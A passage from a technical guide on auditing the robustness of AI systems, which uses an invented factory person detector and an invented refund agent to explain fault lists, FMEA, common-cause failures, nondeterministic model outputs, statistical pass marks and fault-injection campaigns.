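| Operating domain | One press, indoors, ordinary factory lighting, adults walking at up to 1.6 metres per second | Refunds of up to €200, in English, at up to 100 requests an hour |
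| Disturbances | Dust; missing, late or frozen pictures | Late, lost or repeated payment replies; outdated order records |
| Behaviour to be kept | The press stops within 0.5 seconds | At most one payment per order; unclear cases go to staff |
| Pass mark | 99.9% of approaches with dust; every trial with picture faults | No second payment in 500 runs for each fault |
| Exclusions | Children, people crawling, deliberate tampering | Customers who try to trick the agent, whom a security test covers |

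It is easy to define the operating domain too loosely. Schweighofer and colleagues list inadequate domain definitions among the common pitfalls they met when applying the TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue. "Indoor use", for example, would include low evening sun through a skylight, which the maker may never have tested.

Exclusions are legitimate if the supplier gives reasons and the buyer can see them, but they can also make a claim worthless. If the detector's maker excluded "insufficiently cleaned lenses", the dust test would not protect anyone in a factory where dust settles within an hour of cleaning.

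### Drawing the boundary

The detector's camera hangs above the press and takes 25 pictures a second. A small computer runs a neural network that looks for people in each picture, and it sends a stop signal when somebody crosses a yellow line two metres from the press. The computer has 0.2 seconds to react, long enough for the camera to take five pictures, and the brake needs another 0.3 seconds. Somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that half second, so the press has stopped by the time they are 1.2 metres away.

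The maker controls the camera, computer and software, while the factory controls the lighting, power supply, cleaning and brake. The claim that the press stops within 0.5 seconds therefore depends on a brake outside the boundary, and the maker has to state as an assumption that the brake takes 0.3 seconds. A worn brake that takes 0.6 seconds would make the claim false even if the detector worked perfectly.

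The computer belongs inside the boundary because its speed affects the result. AESIA recommends testing on hardware that exactly matches the memory, speed and numerical precision of the final installation. A detector that reacts in 0.1 seconds on an office workstation might need 0.4 seconds on the small computer above the press.

In the refund agent, a language model reads the customer's message and identifies the order. The agent then looks up the order in the shop's database, checks the refund rules, sends a refund request to an outside payment service, waits for a reply and writes to the customer. The agent's supplier controls the instructions, the checks and the code that connects these steps. Other companies run the language model and the payment service, the shop keeps the order records, and customers can write anything.

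After their survey, Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement on outside components. Under this requirement, auditors must also state how limited access to these components restricts the conclusion. For example, a test with a stand-in for the payment service doesn't show how often the real service is late, or whether it fails in ways that the stand-in cannot imitate.

### Walking the data path

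The team writing the fault list traces the data through the whole system. Wherever one part passes data to the next, they ask whether it could be missing, late, wrong, repeated or stale (out of date but apparently current).

A loose cable between the detector's camera and its computer makes pictures go missing, an overloaded computer makes them late, and dust makes them wrong. A faulty memory buffer may deliver the same picture repeatedly, or pictures that are all two seconds old. The computer could then be processing pictures of an empty floor while somebody stands beside the press.

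The refund agent has six such handovers: the customer's message, the model's reading of it, the order record, the result of the rule check, the payment request and the payment reply. Asking five questions at each handover gives 30 candidate faults. Some will be impossible or harmless. The team should strike these out with a written reason instead of deleting them, so that the auditor can disagree.

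Nobody can list every cause of a fault, but many tests do not require such a list. AESIA gives the example of software that ranks employees for promotion. Because the software draws on several sources, information could be missing for many different reasons that are hard to list. The provider therefore assumes that information could be missing for any employee, whatever the reason. The software alerts staff to employees with less information than average and offers a second ranking that estimates the missing information. Similarly, a tester can cut off the detector's pictures without first deciding whether the fault represents a loose cable or a failed camera.

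Each entry also needs an expected safe response, written before the test. The detector should usually stop the press and sound an alarm. The refund agent should usually hold the payment, tell the customer about the delay and pass the case to a person.

### Ranking the faults with FMEA

Engineers have an established method for listing faults, called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For each part of a system, the team writes down what it should do, the ways it could fail (the failure modes), the effect of each failure on the whole system, its likely causes, and how it could be detected. In a common version, the team also scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number", and addresses the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

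Multiplying the scores can mislead. Suppose the team gives a frozen picture 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, for a product of 160. A status screen that often displays the wrong shift number might score 2, 10 and 8, which gives the same product, although only the frozen picture could cause someone to lose a hand. The scores are rankings, so an 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4, and their product has no natural meaning. It is safer to test every fault that could injure someone or lose a lot of money, and to use likelihood and difficulty of detection to decide how much to test the others.

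The likelihood of a fault is particularly hard to estimate for AI components. The factory's maintenance log may record how often cables come loose, but a language model that its supplier updated last week has no comparable history. The team should note where each likelihood score came from, and the auditor should treat a low score without evidence as a guess.

### Checking the list against published faults

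Teams tend to list the faults they have already met. Published collections of real faults are an easy way to find the ones they have missed. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova et al., 2019), an early collection for deep learning, sorts faults into 92 types under five headings: the model, its inputs, training, GPUs and APIs. It draws on 1,059 forum discussions, bug reports and code changes, and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners.

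One interviewee had loaded image data with the colour-channel dimension in the wrong position, and the program ran without an error message. An update to the camera's software might cause a similar fault, which the detector's team could easily miss if they think only about dust and cables.

The collection remains useful as a checklist, and *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) used it as the reference for classifying faults in test collections. However, many of its fault types, such as wrong labels or too little training data, arise during development. An auditor can look for these in the developer's records, but a tester cannot introduce them into a finished detector.

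The refund agent's list of faults needs a newer source. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and identified 34 types. The largest of their four groups was supporting infrastructure, with 155 faults. The most common root cause was mismatched data formats (28.0%), followed by changes in outside software that a project depends on (21.9%).

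Two of the cases Shah and colleagues describe are directly relevant to double refunds. In one project, a wrong setting made the whole process run several times and repeat its calls to outside tools. In another, the agent software and the model supplier's interface handled streamed replies differently, which also caused redundant tool calls. A refund agent with either fault might pay twice even when the payment service works normally, so testing only with late replies would miss it. They also found 47 faults in failure handling and general implementation, including a database program that hid the errors from a failed deletion.

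These counts don't show how often faults occur in operation. They come from bug reports on popular Python projects, and people readily report a program that won't install but may never report a silent failure. In a survey of 145 practitioners, 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered, but fewer than half had worked with agents for a year or more. Some suggested adding errors of meaning and poor coordination between agents.

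*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) is a more specialised collection, covering a common way of connecting models to tools. Its review of earlier work mentions a taxonomy that includes regressions after a model update. The refund team should add these regressions to its list because the team does not control the language model.

### Faults that strike many parts at once

FMEA normally takes one failure at a time, so it can miss a single cause that disables several parts together. Engineers call this a common-cause fault. Suppose the detector's maker adds a second camera, and each camera fails in one shift out of 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail in the same shift once in a million shifts. If one failure in ten comes from the power supply that the cameras share, both fail about once in 10,000 shifts:

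P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

Here *p* is the chance that one camera fails and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause. The shared supply makes a double failure about a hundred times more likely, and a third camera on the same supply would hardly help.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo, which operates a fleet of driverless taxis there, had planned for dark signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, and sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this arrangement had worked in smaller outages, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

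In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported no notable trouble at dark signals during the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars remained stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The total includes stops for other reasons, such as congestion, and Waymo gave no breakdown, so it does not show how many cars were stuck at dark signals.

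The city described the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were on hold for most of the two hours and 36 minutes they spent on those calls. A stalled car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. The city acknowledged that its records were not designed to measure the cars' effects, which are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

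Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The surge had therefore slowed both the normal source of help and the emergency one. Some taxis were also blocking others. A commentary by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent.

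A fault list with the entry "one car meets a dark signal" would not have revealed this problem. Waiting for a person is a cautious response for one car, but it depends on somebody being free to answer. The list needed an entry like "hundreds of cars meet dark signals in the same hour, with the usual number of remote staff". Waymo (2025) had announced a month earlier that TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance, with a site visit of several days, and confirmed that it followed an industry best practice. The announcement does not mention surges or staffing levels, so readers could not tell whether the auditors had considered them. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a blackout area, which reduces the number of requests.

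The refund agent has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Suppose two employees can each handle ten unclear cases an hour, and eight cases normally arrive in total. If the payment service goes down and the agent passes all 100 requests an hour to them, the backlog grows by 80 an hour and reaches 240 after three hours. To find such faults, the team can list everything that several parts share, such as power, a network, a supplier, a software update or a group of employees, and ask what would happen if each one failed.

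### Six entries for each system

A full list would be longer and would record each fault's severity and likelihood. These entries show the level of detail a tester needs.

**Person detector**

| Fault and place | Size and timing | Expected safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Dust on the lens | Blocks 20% of the light during an approach | Press stops within 0.5 seconds |
| No pictures from the camera | Cable unplugged as somebody crosses the line | Press stops within 0.5 seconds; alarm sounds |
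| Frozen picture in the computer's memory | Same picture repeated from just before the crossing | Press stops within 0.5 seconds; alarm sounds |
| Late pictures from an overloaded computer | Each picture 0.3 seconds late, for one minute | Press stops; log records the delay |
| Wrong colour order after a camera update | From the next restart | Start-up check keeps the press off |
| Power dip affecting camera, computer and lamps | Half a second, while the press is running | Press stops and stays off until an operator resets it |

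**Refund agent**

| Fault and place | Size and timing | Expected safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Payment reply lost after the money has gone | No reply for 30 seconds | Agent checks the payment's status before any retry; one payment at most |
| Payment service repeats its confirmation | Same message twice, five seconds apart | One payment and one entry in the log |
| Stale order record | One hour old, from before a refund by staff | Agent checks the payment records and pays nothing |
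| Agent software repeats the payment request | Two identical requests within a second | Payment step rejects the second |
| Updated model returns the amount in a new format | Overnight, without notice | Format check holds the refund; staff receive the case |
| Payment service unavailable to all customers | Three hours at 100 requests an hour | Agent queues the refunds, alerts staff once, and pays each refund once after recovery |

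### Judging whether the list is complete enough

No auditor can prove that a fault list is complete. Humbatova and colleagues faced a similar problem in deciding how many bug reports and discussions to read. They stopped when a round of reading produced no new broader categories. That round, of 315 items, still produced 13 new fault types, and the interviews then added 27 more types and two subcategories. A team that has stopped finding new kinds of fault may only have exhausted one source, so the auditor should ask for a different one. The people who clean the lens or answer customers' complaints, for example, may know of faults that appear in no bug report.

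The auditor can also ask two people to list the faults separately and then compare the lists. If one person finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, they have found 23 in total. A standard estimate of the true number is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, which suggests that about two are missing. This assumes that the two people worked independently and every fault was equally easy to find. In practice, both people tend to miss obscure faults, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate is therefore more useful for rejecting a poor list than for approving a good one.

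Before approving a list, the auditor should trace each serious risk to a test and confirm that the team has answered all five questions for every handover. The team should also have checked the published collections and the shared causes, and given a reason for each fault it removed. The auditor can then take several past incidents from similar products and see whether the list covers them. If the list misses an incident that could have injured somebody, the team should work out which question it failed to ask, then ask it about the rest of the system.

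## Setting pass marks and numbers of runs when behaviour varies

Suppose a tester delays one reply from the payment service, and the invented refund agent correctly pays the customer only once. An agent that pays twice after one late reply in ten would pass the same test nine times out of ten. One passing run therefore proves little, and a pass mark has to include both the number of runs and the number that may fail.

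NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft US guide to testing language models and agents. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft presents the number of runs per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They argue that two agents with the same average score may fail differently. One may always fail on the same few tasks, so its developers can find and fix the failures, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

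### Why identical tests give different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a score *yᵢ* for every possible token *i*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

The software then samples a token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities. *T* is a setting called the temperature. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more probable, and as it approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Operators who want repeatable answers therefore set the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness.

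Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so in practice (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the variation at temperature zero to server load. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same refund request can therefore produce different answers at noon and at midnight if the server is busier at one time than the other.

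These tiny differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the two answers diverged from there. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found little variation in probabilities close to 0 or 1, and suggests that models with shorter answers are less likely to be affected. If an agent writes pages of reasoning before it acts, there are many points at which a small difference can change what it writes next.

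The model itself may also change. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. That model is long out of date, but a supplier can still change a model without renaming it, or withdraw it altogether. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested eight models through a commercial service. Four were no longer available ten weeks later, so nobody can repeat the study as designed. An auditor should keep the raw outputs and the date of every run.

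Variation from tools and data is the easiest to overlook. If the refund agent records a refund in the first run, that refund is still in the order database when the second run starts. The agent may then decline to pay because the customer already has the money, and the tester will count the run as clean even though the late reply had no effect on the result. The tester should restore the same starting data before each run.

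The invented person detector's results vary for other reasons. A neural network will often give the same result every time it processes the same saved video on the same computer. But in the factory, dust settles differently, the light changes, and people approach the press in different ways.

### Variation measured at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slows the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

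How much a model's score varies with hardware and batch size depends on the test. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or about three questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. A 32-bit format almost eliminated the variation on both tests.

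*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) also found distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs with one small commercial model and 9% with an open one. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) repeated data-analysis tasks ten times in each configuration and concluded that temperature zero does not guarantee identical results. By contrast, *MemCode* (2026) reports that total scores differed by at most 13 questions across six runs of a 1,540-question test. A stable total suggests that the average is stable, but it can hide changes in individual answers, since some may go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right.

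Differences in wording are often harmless. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran older models ten times on each question. In a task about humorous edits of film and band names, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, although its text was never identical across all ten. In college mathematics, it gave the same answer every time for only half of the questions. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) separates technical variation in a model from variation in the process that uses it. For the refund agent, the tester should count payments and ignore how the agent words its apology.

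An AI agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two collections, one of which simulates customer service. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. To measure consistency, they computed (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, where *p̂* is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. The average score was low for all the models, including recent ones. Even a high score would not have shown that an agent works, because an agent that fails every time also scores 1.

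Fixing a random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random choices, usually lets a developer reproduce a failure and study it if the software, hardware and batch size also stay the same. But the seed does not control rounding or server load, and Yuan and colleagues saw answers change even when it was fixed. Some services do not offer a seed setting. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing patient details from medical text, used an Amazon interface without one, and one of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, also rejected the temperature setting.

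Even a reproducible run gives only one of the many results customers could see, and a supplier could try 20 seeds and submit the best. Testing at temperature zero is also unrepresentative if the product runs at another temperature. *GYROval* (2026) cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may only move the variation from repeated runs to differences between questions, or may bias the estimate. The tester should use the product's own settings, let the seed vary, and spread the runs over busy and quiet hours.

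### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this chance to be at most α for a system that only just misses the pass mark, where α is the accepted risk of a false pass:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest number of runs:

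n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

To support a claim of "under 1% failures" with α = 0.05, the tester needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up to 299 runs without a failure. A claim of "under 0.1%" requires 2,995. At this confidence level, the number of runs is approximately 3 divided by the maximum failure rate being claimed.

If some runs fail, the exact binomial bound gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result. For *x* failures in *n* runs, the upper limit p_U is the solution of

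Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(n, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *n*. The left side is the chance of seeing *x* failures or fewer if the true rate is p_U. With no failures the equation reduces to p_U = 1 − α^(1/n).

| Result | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 run, no failures | 95% |
| 20 runs, no failures | 13.9% |
| 299 runs, no failures | 1.0% |
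| 473 runs, 1 failure | 1.0% |
| 500 runs, no failures | 0.6% |
| 500 runs, 1 failure | 0.95% |
| 2,995 runs, no failures | 0.1% |

The refund agent's pass mark of no second payment in 500 runs therefore supports a failure rate under 0.6% for each fault. The detector's claim of a stop "in every trial" when pictures freeze is incomplete because it doesn't give the number of trials. Even 20 trials without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of one in eight. The claim about dust requires success in 99.9% of approaches, and supporting it takes 2,995 approaches without a failure. At one approach to the press every two minutes, this would take about 100 hours.

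"95% confidence" means that a system whose true failure rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what share of the systems suppliers submit are bad.

A failure rate is easier to judge as a count of expected failures. Suppose people approach the detector 200 times per shift and the lens is dusty 2% of the time, which gives about four dusty-lens approaches per shift. At the permitted rate of one miss in 1,000, the detector would miss somebody about once in 250 shifts, or every twelve weeks in a factory with three shifts a day. The owner might well find that too often without a second safeguard.

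All these figures hold only if the test resembles normal use. If the testers always wear bright jackets and the factory's staff do not, 2,995 approaches without a failure support a claim only about people in bright jackets.

### Success in every one of several runs

A customer who relies on an agent repeatedly may care more about completing a whole series of runs without a failure than about the average run. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) uses pass^k, the probability that *k* repeated runs of the same task all succeed. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a pass^8 of 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time would complete 100 requests without a failure about 90% of the time.

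Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^8 scores, because success rates can vary between tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 95 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other five has an average of 95% and a pass^8 of 95%, since repeating the tasks doesn't change the results. Gupta notes that runs may not be independent, in which case the simple power formula can be wrong. A tester should therefore measure pass^k task by task instead of raising the overall average to a power.

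For one task with *n* runs and *s* successes, the usual estimate of pass^k is C(s, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure. Nine successes in ten runs give an estimate for pass^8 of 9/45, or 20%. The next ten runs might give 100%, so the tester has to average over many tasks or run each task many more times. Gupta made only two runs per configuration on 20 tasks, which is enough to estimate pass^2 but not reliability over longer series.

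### New cases and repeats of one case

Suppose the refund agent's supplier writes 100 test conversations, runs each ten times and reports 1,000 runs. Repeats of a conversation tend to have the same result, since an agent that misreads an unusual order number once will probably misread it again. Statisticians describe this with a within-case correlation *ρ*. It is 0 if a repeat is as informative as a new case, and 1 if every repeat of a case has the same result. With *c* cases and *m* runs of each, the effective number of runs is

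n_eff = c × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 100 cases, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. Doubling the runs to 20 per case raises it only to about 190, and no number of runs can raise it above 200. Adding another 100 cases, run ten times each, would double it to about 364.

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible and may be too low. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had models draw yes-or-no conclusions from the same simulated data three times. Variation between runs on the same data made up 26%, 41% and 46% of the variance of a single decision for three of the models, which implies correlations of about 0.74, 0.59 and 0.54. With these values, the supplier's 1,000 runs would give as much information as 131 to 171 independent runs. The analysis was exploratory and used only 20 data samples per condition,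 so the figures cannot be carried over directly to a refund agent.

The detector is an extreme case because its computer always gives the same result for the same video. Replaying 100 saved videos ten times each gives a correlation of 1 between runs of the same video, so the 1,000 runs provide no more information than 100.

When every run succeeds, the tester has no variation from which to estimate the correlation. Treating all 1,000 clean runs as independent gives an upper limit of 0.3%. Using the effective number of 182 gives roughly 1.6%, and counting each conversation once gives 3.0%. The auditor should accept 3.0% unless the supplier has other evidence about the correlation, for example from an earlier version that sometimes failed.

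Whether repeated runs are enough depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which presents the institute's AI 800-3 of February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs can measure benchmark accuracy to any desired precision, but they cannot remove the uncertainty in generalized accuracy that comes from the choice of questions. A robustness claim nearly always concerns the wider population, because customers' conversations will differ from the supplier's 100.

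NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's capability. It applied them to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. A set of these models averaged about 83% on two logic and reading tasks, but the sources of variation differed. Results varied more between questions in the task about simple tables, and more between repeated runs of the same question in the task about logical fallacies. A tester with money for more runs would therefore gain more from new questions in the first task and from repeats in the second. The method often gives narrower uncertainty ranges than simple averages, but it makes additional assumptions, and a test with almost no failures provides little data to check them.

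A simpler approach is to resample whole cases, keeping the repeats of each case together. Sarkar did this with eight models he had ranked by how consistently they identified a prompt's structure. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, while the top two each kept their places in only 68%. When a supplier advertises the highest robustness score in a small comparison, that ranking may be due to the choice of test cases.

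### Requiring every fault test to pass

A fault list may contain 20 conditions, each with its own test. If a certificate requires the system to pass all 20, the number of tests is no reason to make each one stricter. Suppose the system's true performance with late payment replies is below the pass mark. Its chance of passing that test is at most 5%, and because it must also pass the other 19, its chance of getting the certificate is no higher. Researchers do need a stricter standard for each test if they run 20 and report whichever ones succeed, because at least one will probably succeed by luck.

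Requiring a system to pass all 20 tests, each with no failures in 299 runs, can reject good systems. Suppose a system fails 0.1% of the time under every condition, a tenth of the 1% pass mark. Its chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure is 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74%. Its chance of passing all 20 independent tests is 0.74²⁰, or about 0.25%, so the certifier would reject about 399 out of 400 systems of this quality.

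Longer tests that allow a few failures solve most of this problem. In every row below, the risk of a false pass is at or just under 5% for a system that fails 1% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Runs per condition | Chance that a system failing 0.1% of the time passes one test | Chance that it passes all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 18% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 59% |
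| 4 | 913 | 99.8% | 95% |

The last plan takes 18,260 runs instead of 5,980. That many runs is practical for testing a refund agent in a test installation, but probably not for testing a detector with people walking up to a press. The detector's maker could improve the detector, shorten the fault list by merging conditions that have the same effect, or test some conditions with recorded video.

An allowance of four failures can look careless when a failure could sever someone's hand. The auditor should require an explanation for every failure, even those within the allowance. If all four failures involve people carrying large boxes, the failures are not random, and the system needs a separate test with people carrying boxes.

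### Trying again after a failed test

Suppose a system's true failure rate is exactly the 1% limit, so it has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the supplier may repeat the test with new runs until the system passes, it has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of passing within five attempts. A buyer who sees only the passing report would not know about any earlier failed attempts.

Extending a test has a similar effect. A supplier who sees one failure in 299 runs, where none is allowed, might continue to 473 runs, where one is allowed. Each rule alone limits the risk of a false pass to 5%, but a supplier who may use either has two chances to pass, which raises the risk to about 7.6%.

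The auditor should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and require a record of all of them. If the plan allows five attempts, each can carry a 1% risk of a false pass, which keeps the total risk just under 5%. Each attempt then needs 459 clean runs. The plan must also state how to combine results. Sarkar measured some prompts in more than one round and found that switching between two equally defensible rules for merging the rounds changed the main result by 7 percentage points.

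A supplier who has repaired a real defect should get another test, with the earlier runs counted as results for the old version. The auditor should ask what changed and use new test cases, because a developer can adjust a system to pass the cases it failed. If the repair had no effect, the second test just gives the same system another chance to pass.

Sequential tests allow the tester to look at the results after every run without raising the risk in this way. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War. The tester names a good failure rate, say 0.1%, and a bad one, say 1%, and keeps track of how much better the bad rate explains the results so far:

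Λ = P(results if p = 1%) / P(results if p = 0.1%)

The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 10, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. To keep the risks of wrongly passing and wrongly failing a system at about 5% each, the test passes the system once the ratio falls to 1/19 and fails it once the ratio reaches 19. A system with no failures passes after 326 runs, and one with a single failure passes after 581. A system with two failures in the first 185 runs fails the test.

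Sequential tests save the most runs on bad systems. A system that fails in a tenth of its runs will typically be rejected after about 20, whereas a fixed plan might have required hundreds. A system with a failure rate between the two marks can take much longer, so the plan needs a maximum number of runs and a rule for what happens if the test reaches it. Sequential tests, like fixed ones, assume independent runs, and repeats of one conversation violate that assumption.

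### The limit for very rare failures

The number of clean runs needed grows in proportion to the safety a supplier wants to claim. Showing that the detector misses fewer than one person in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean approaches, or more than a year of continuous testing at one every two minutes. The zero-failure rule requires three billion flight hours for aviation's one-in-a-billion target. Ten thousand aircraft flying nonstop would need 34 years to reach that total, and the count might have to start again after any change to the software.

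Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software at this level. They also considered a workaround in which several teams write separate versions of a program that check one another. As with the detector's two cameras, the benefit depends on how often the versions fail together, and showing that they fail independently enough would again take an infeasible amount of testing.

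Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year using Bayesian reasoning, in which a person revises an initial degree of belief as evidence arrives. Someone who starts with almost no opinion about a system's failure rate and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it roughly even odds of surviving another 1,000. To believe after such a test that the system will run for a billion hours without failure, the person must have believed it nearly as strongly before the test.

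Defenders of Bayesian methods reply that assessors often do know something before the test. They may have records from similar products, a simple design or a mathematical proof about part of the code. Suppose an auditor judges that a system has probability *θ* of being unable to fail in a particular way, and assumes the worst about the remaining possibilities. After *n* clean runs, the chance that the next run fails is at most

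(1 − θ) / (θ × e × n)

where *e* is about 2.718. With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 clean runs, the limit is about one in 24,000. An auditor who starts with no preference for any failure rate would arrive at about one in 1,000 from the same runs. The difference comes entirely from the prior judgement: with θ = 0.5, the limit is only about one in 2,700.

The reply works well where someone can justify the 90%. For example, the refund agent's supplier could add a short check to the payment code that rejects any second payment with the same order number. Reviewers can read the whole check, and it works the same way whatever the language model writes. An auditor might reasonably start with high confidence that a double payment is impossible, and 1,000 clean runs would add to that confidence.

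It is much harder to justify for the detector's neural network. Such networks do miss people, so the probability that this one cannot miss anyone is close to zero, and the formula then gives no useful limit. Results from an earlier version or another factory could count as prior evidence, but the auditor would have to decide how much weight to give them under different dust and lighting. If the factory needs a lower miss rate than the maker can demonstrate by testing, the owner should add a different kind of safeguard, such as a pressure mat that sits in front of the press and has its own power supply and controller.

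## Fault tests on trained models: hardware, weights, sensors and data

Once the invented person detector has a fault list and pass marks, the tester can start damaging it on purpose. Engineers call a planned series of these tests a campaign. It starts with a reference run. The tester plays recordings of people approaching the press through the undamaged detector and saves the time of every stop signal. The tester then introduces one fault, plays the same recordings again and compares the stop signals with those from the reference run.

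The tester should do the clean run at least twice. If the clean runs differ from each other, a difference after an injection is weak evidence that the fault caused it. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) deals with this problem in language models by always taking the highest-scoring token, so that the same prompt gives the same answer. This makes a fault easier to trace, but the runs that decide whether the product passes still need to use the product's own settings.

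Each injection has one of four outcomes. The counts here are invented.

| Outcome | What the tester sees | Count in 1,000 injections |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The same stop signals as in the clean run, on time | 962 |
| Detected | The press stops and an alarm sounds | 21 |
| Silent failure | A stop signal is missing or late, with no alarm | 4 |
| Crash | The computer freezes or restarts | 13 |

Of the 38 faults that had an effect, four went unnoticed. The maker could advertise this result as "99.6% safe", a figure that depends mostly on the 962 faults that had no effect. The 13 crashes are safe only if the press stops when the computer stops responding, which the tester has to check on the real machine. A needless stop without an alarm is also a wrong result, but it should have its own row because it interrupts production rather than injuring the operator.

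Researchers define failure in different ways. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, count a failure when a fault changes the network's top answer. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, check whether the top answer is correct. If a detector misses a crouching worker both before and after the fault, comparing the two runs shows no change. An auditor needs to compare the faulty run with the fault-free run to see what the fault did, and with the correct answer to apply the pass mark.

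### What a flipped bit does to a number

Radiation, electrical noise and ageing can turn a 0 into a 1 inside a chip, or the reverse, without breaking anything permanently. Engineers call this a soft error. Its effect depends on which bit it hits. A common 32-bit format stores a number as one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a whole number *E*, and 23 fraction bits that form a whole number *F*:

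value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F / 2²³)

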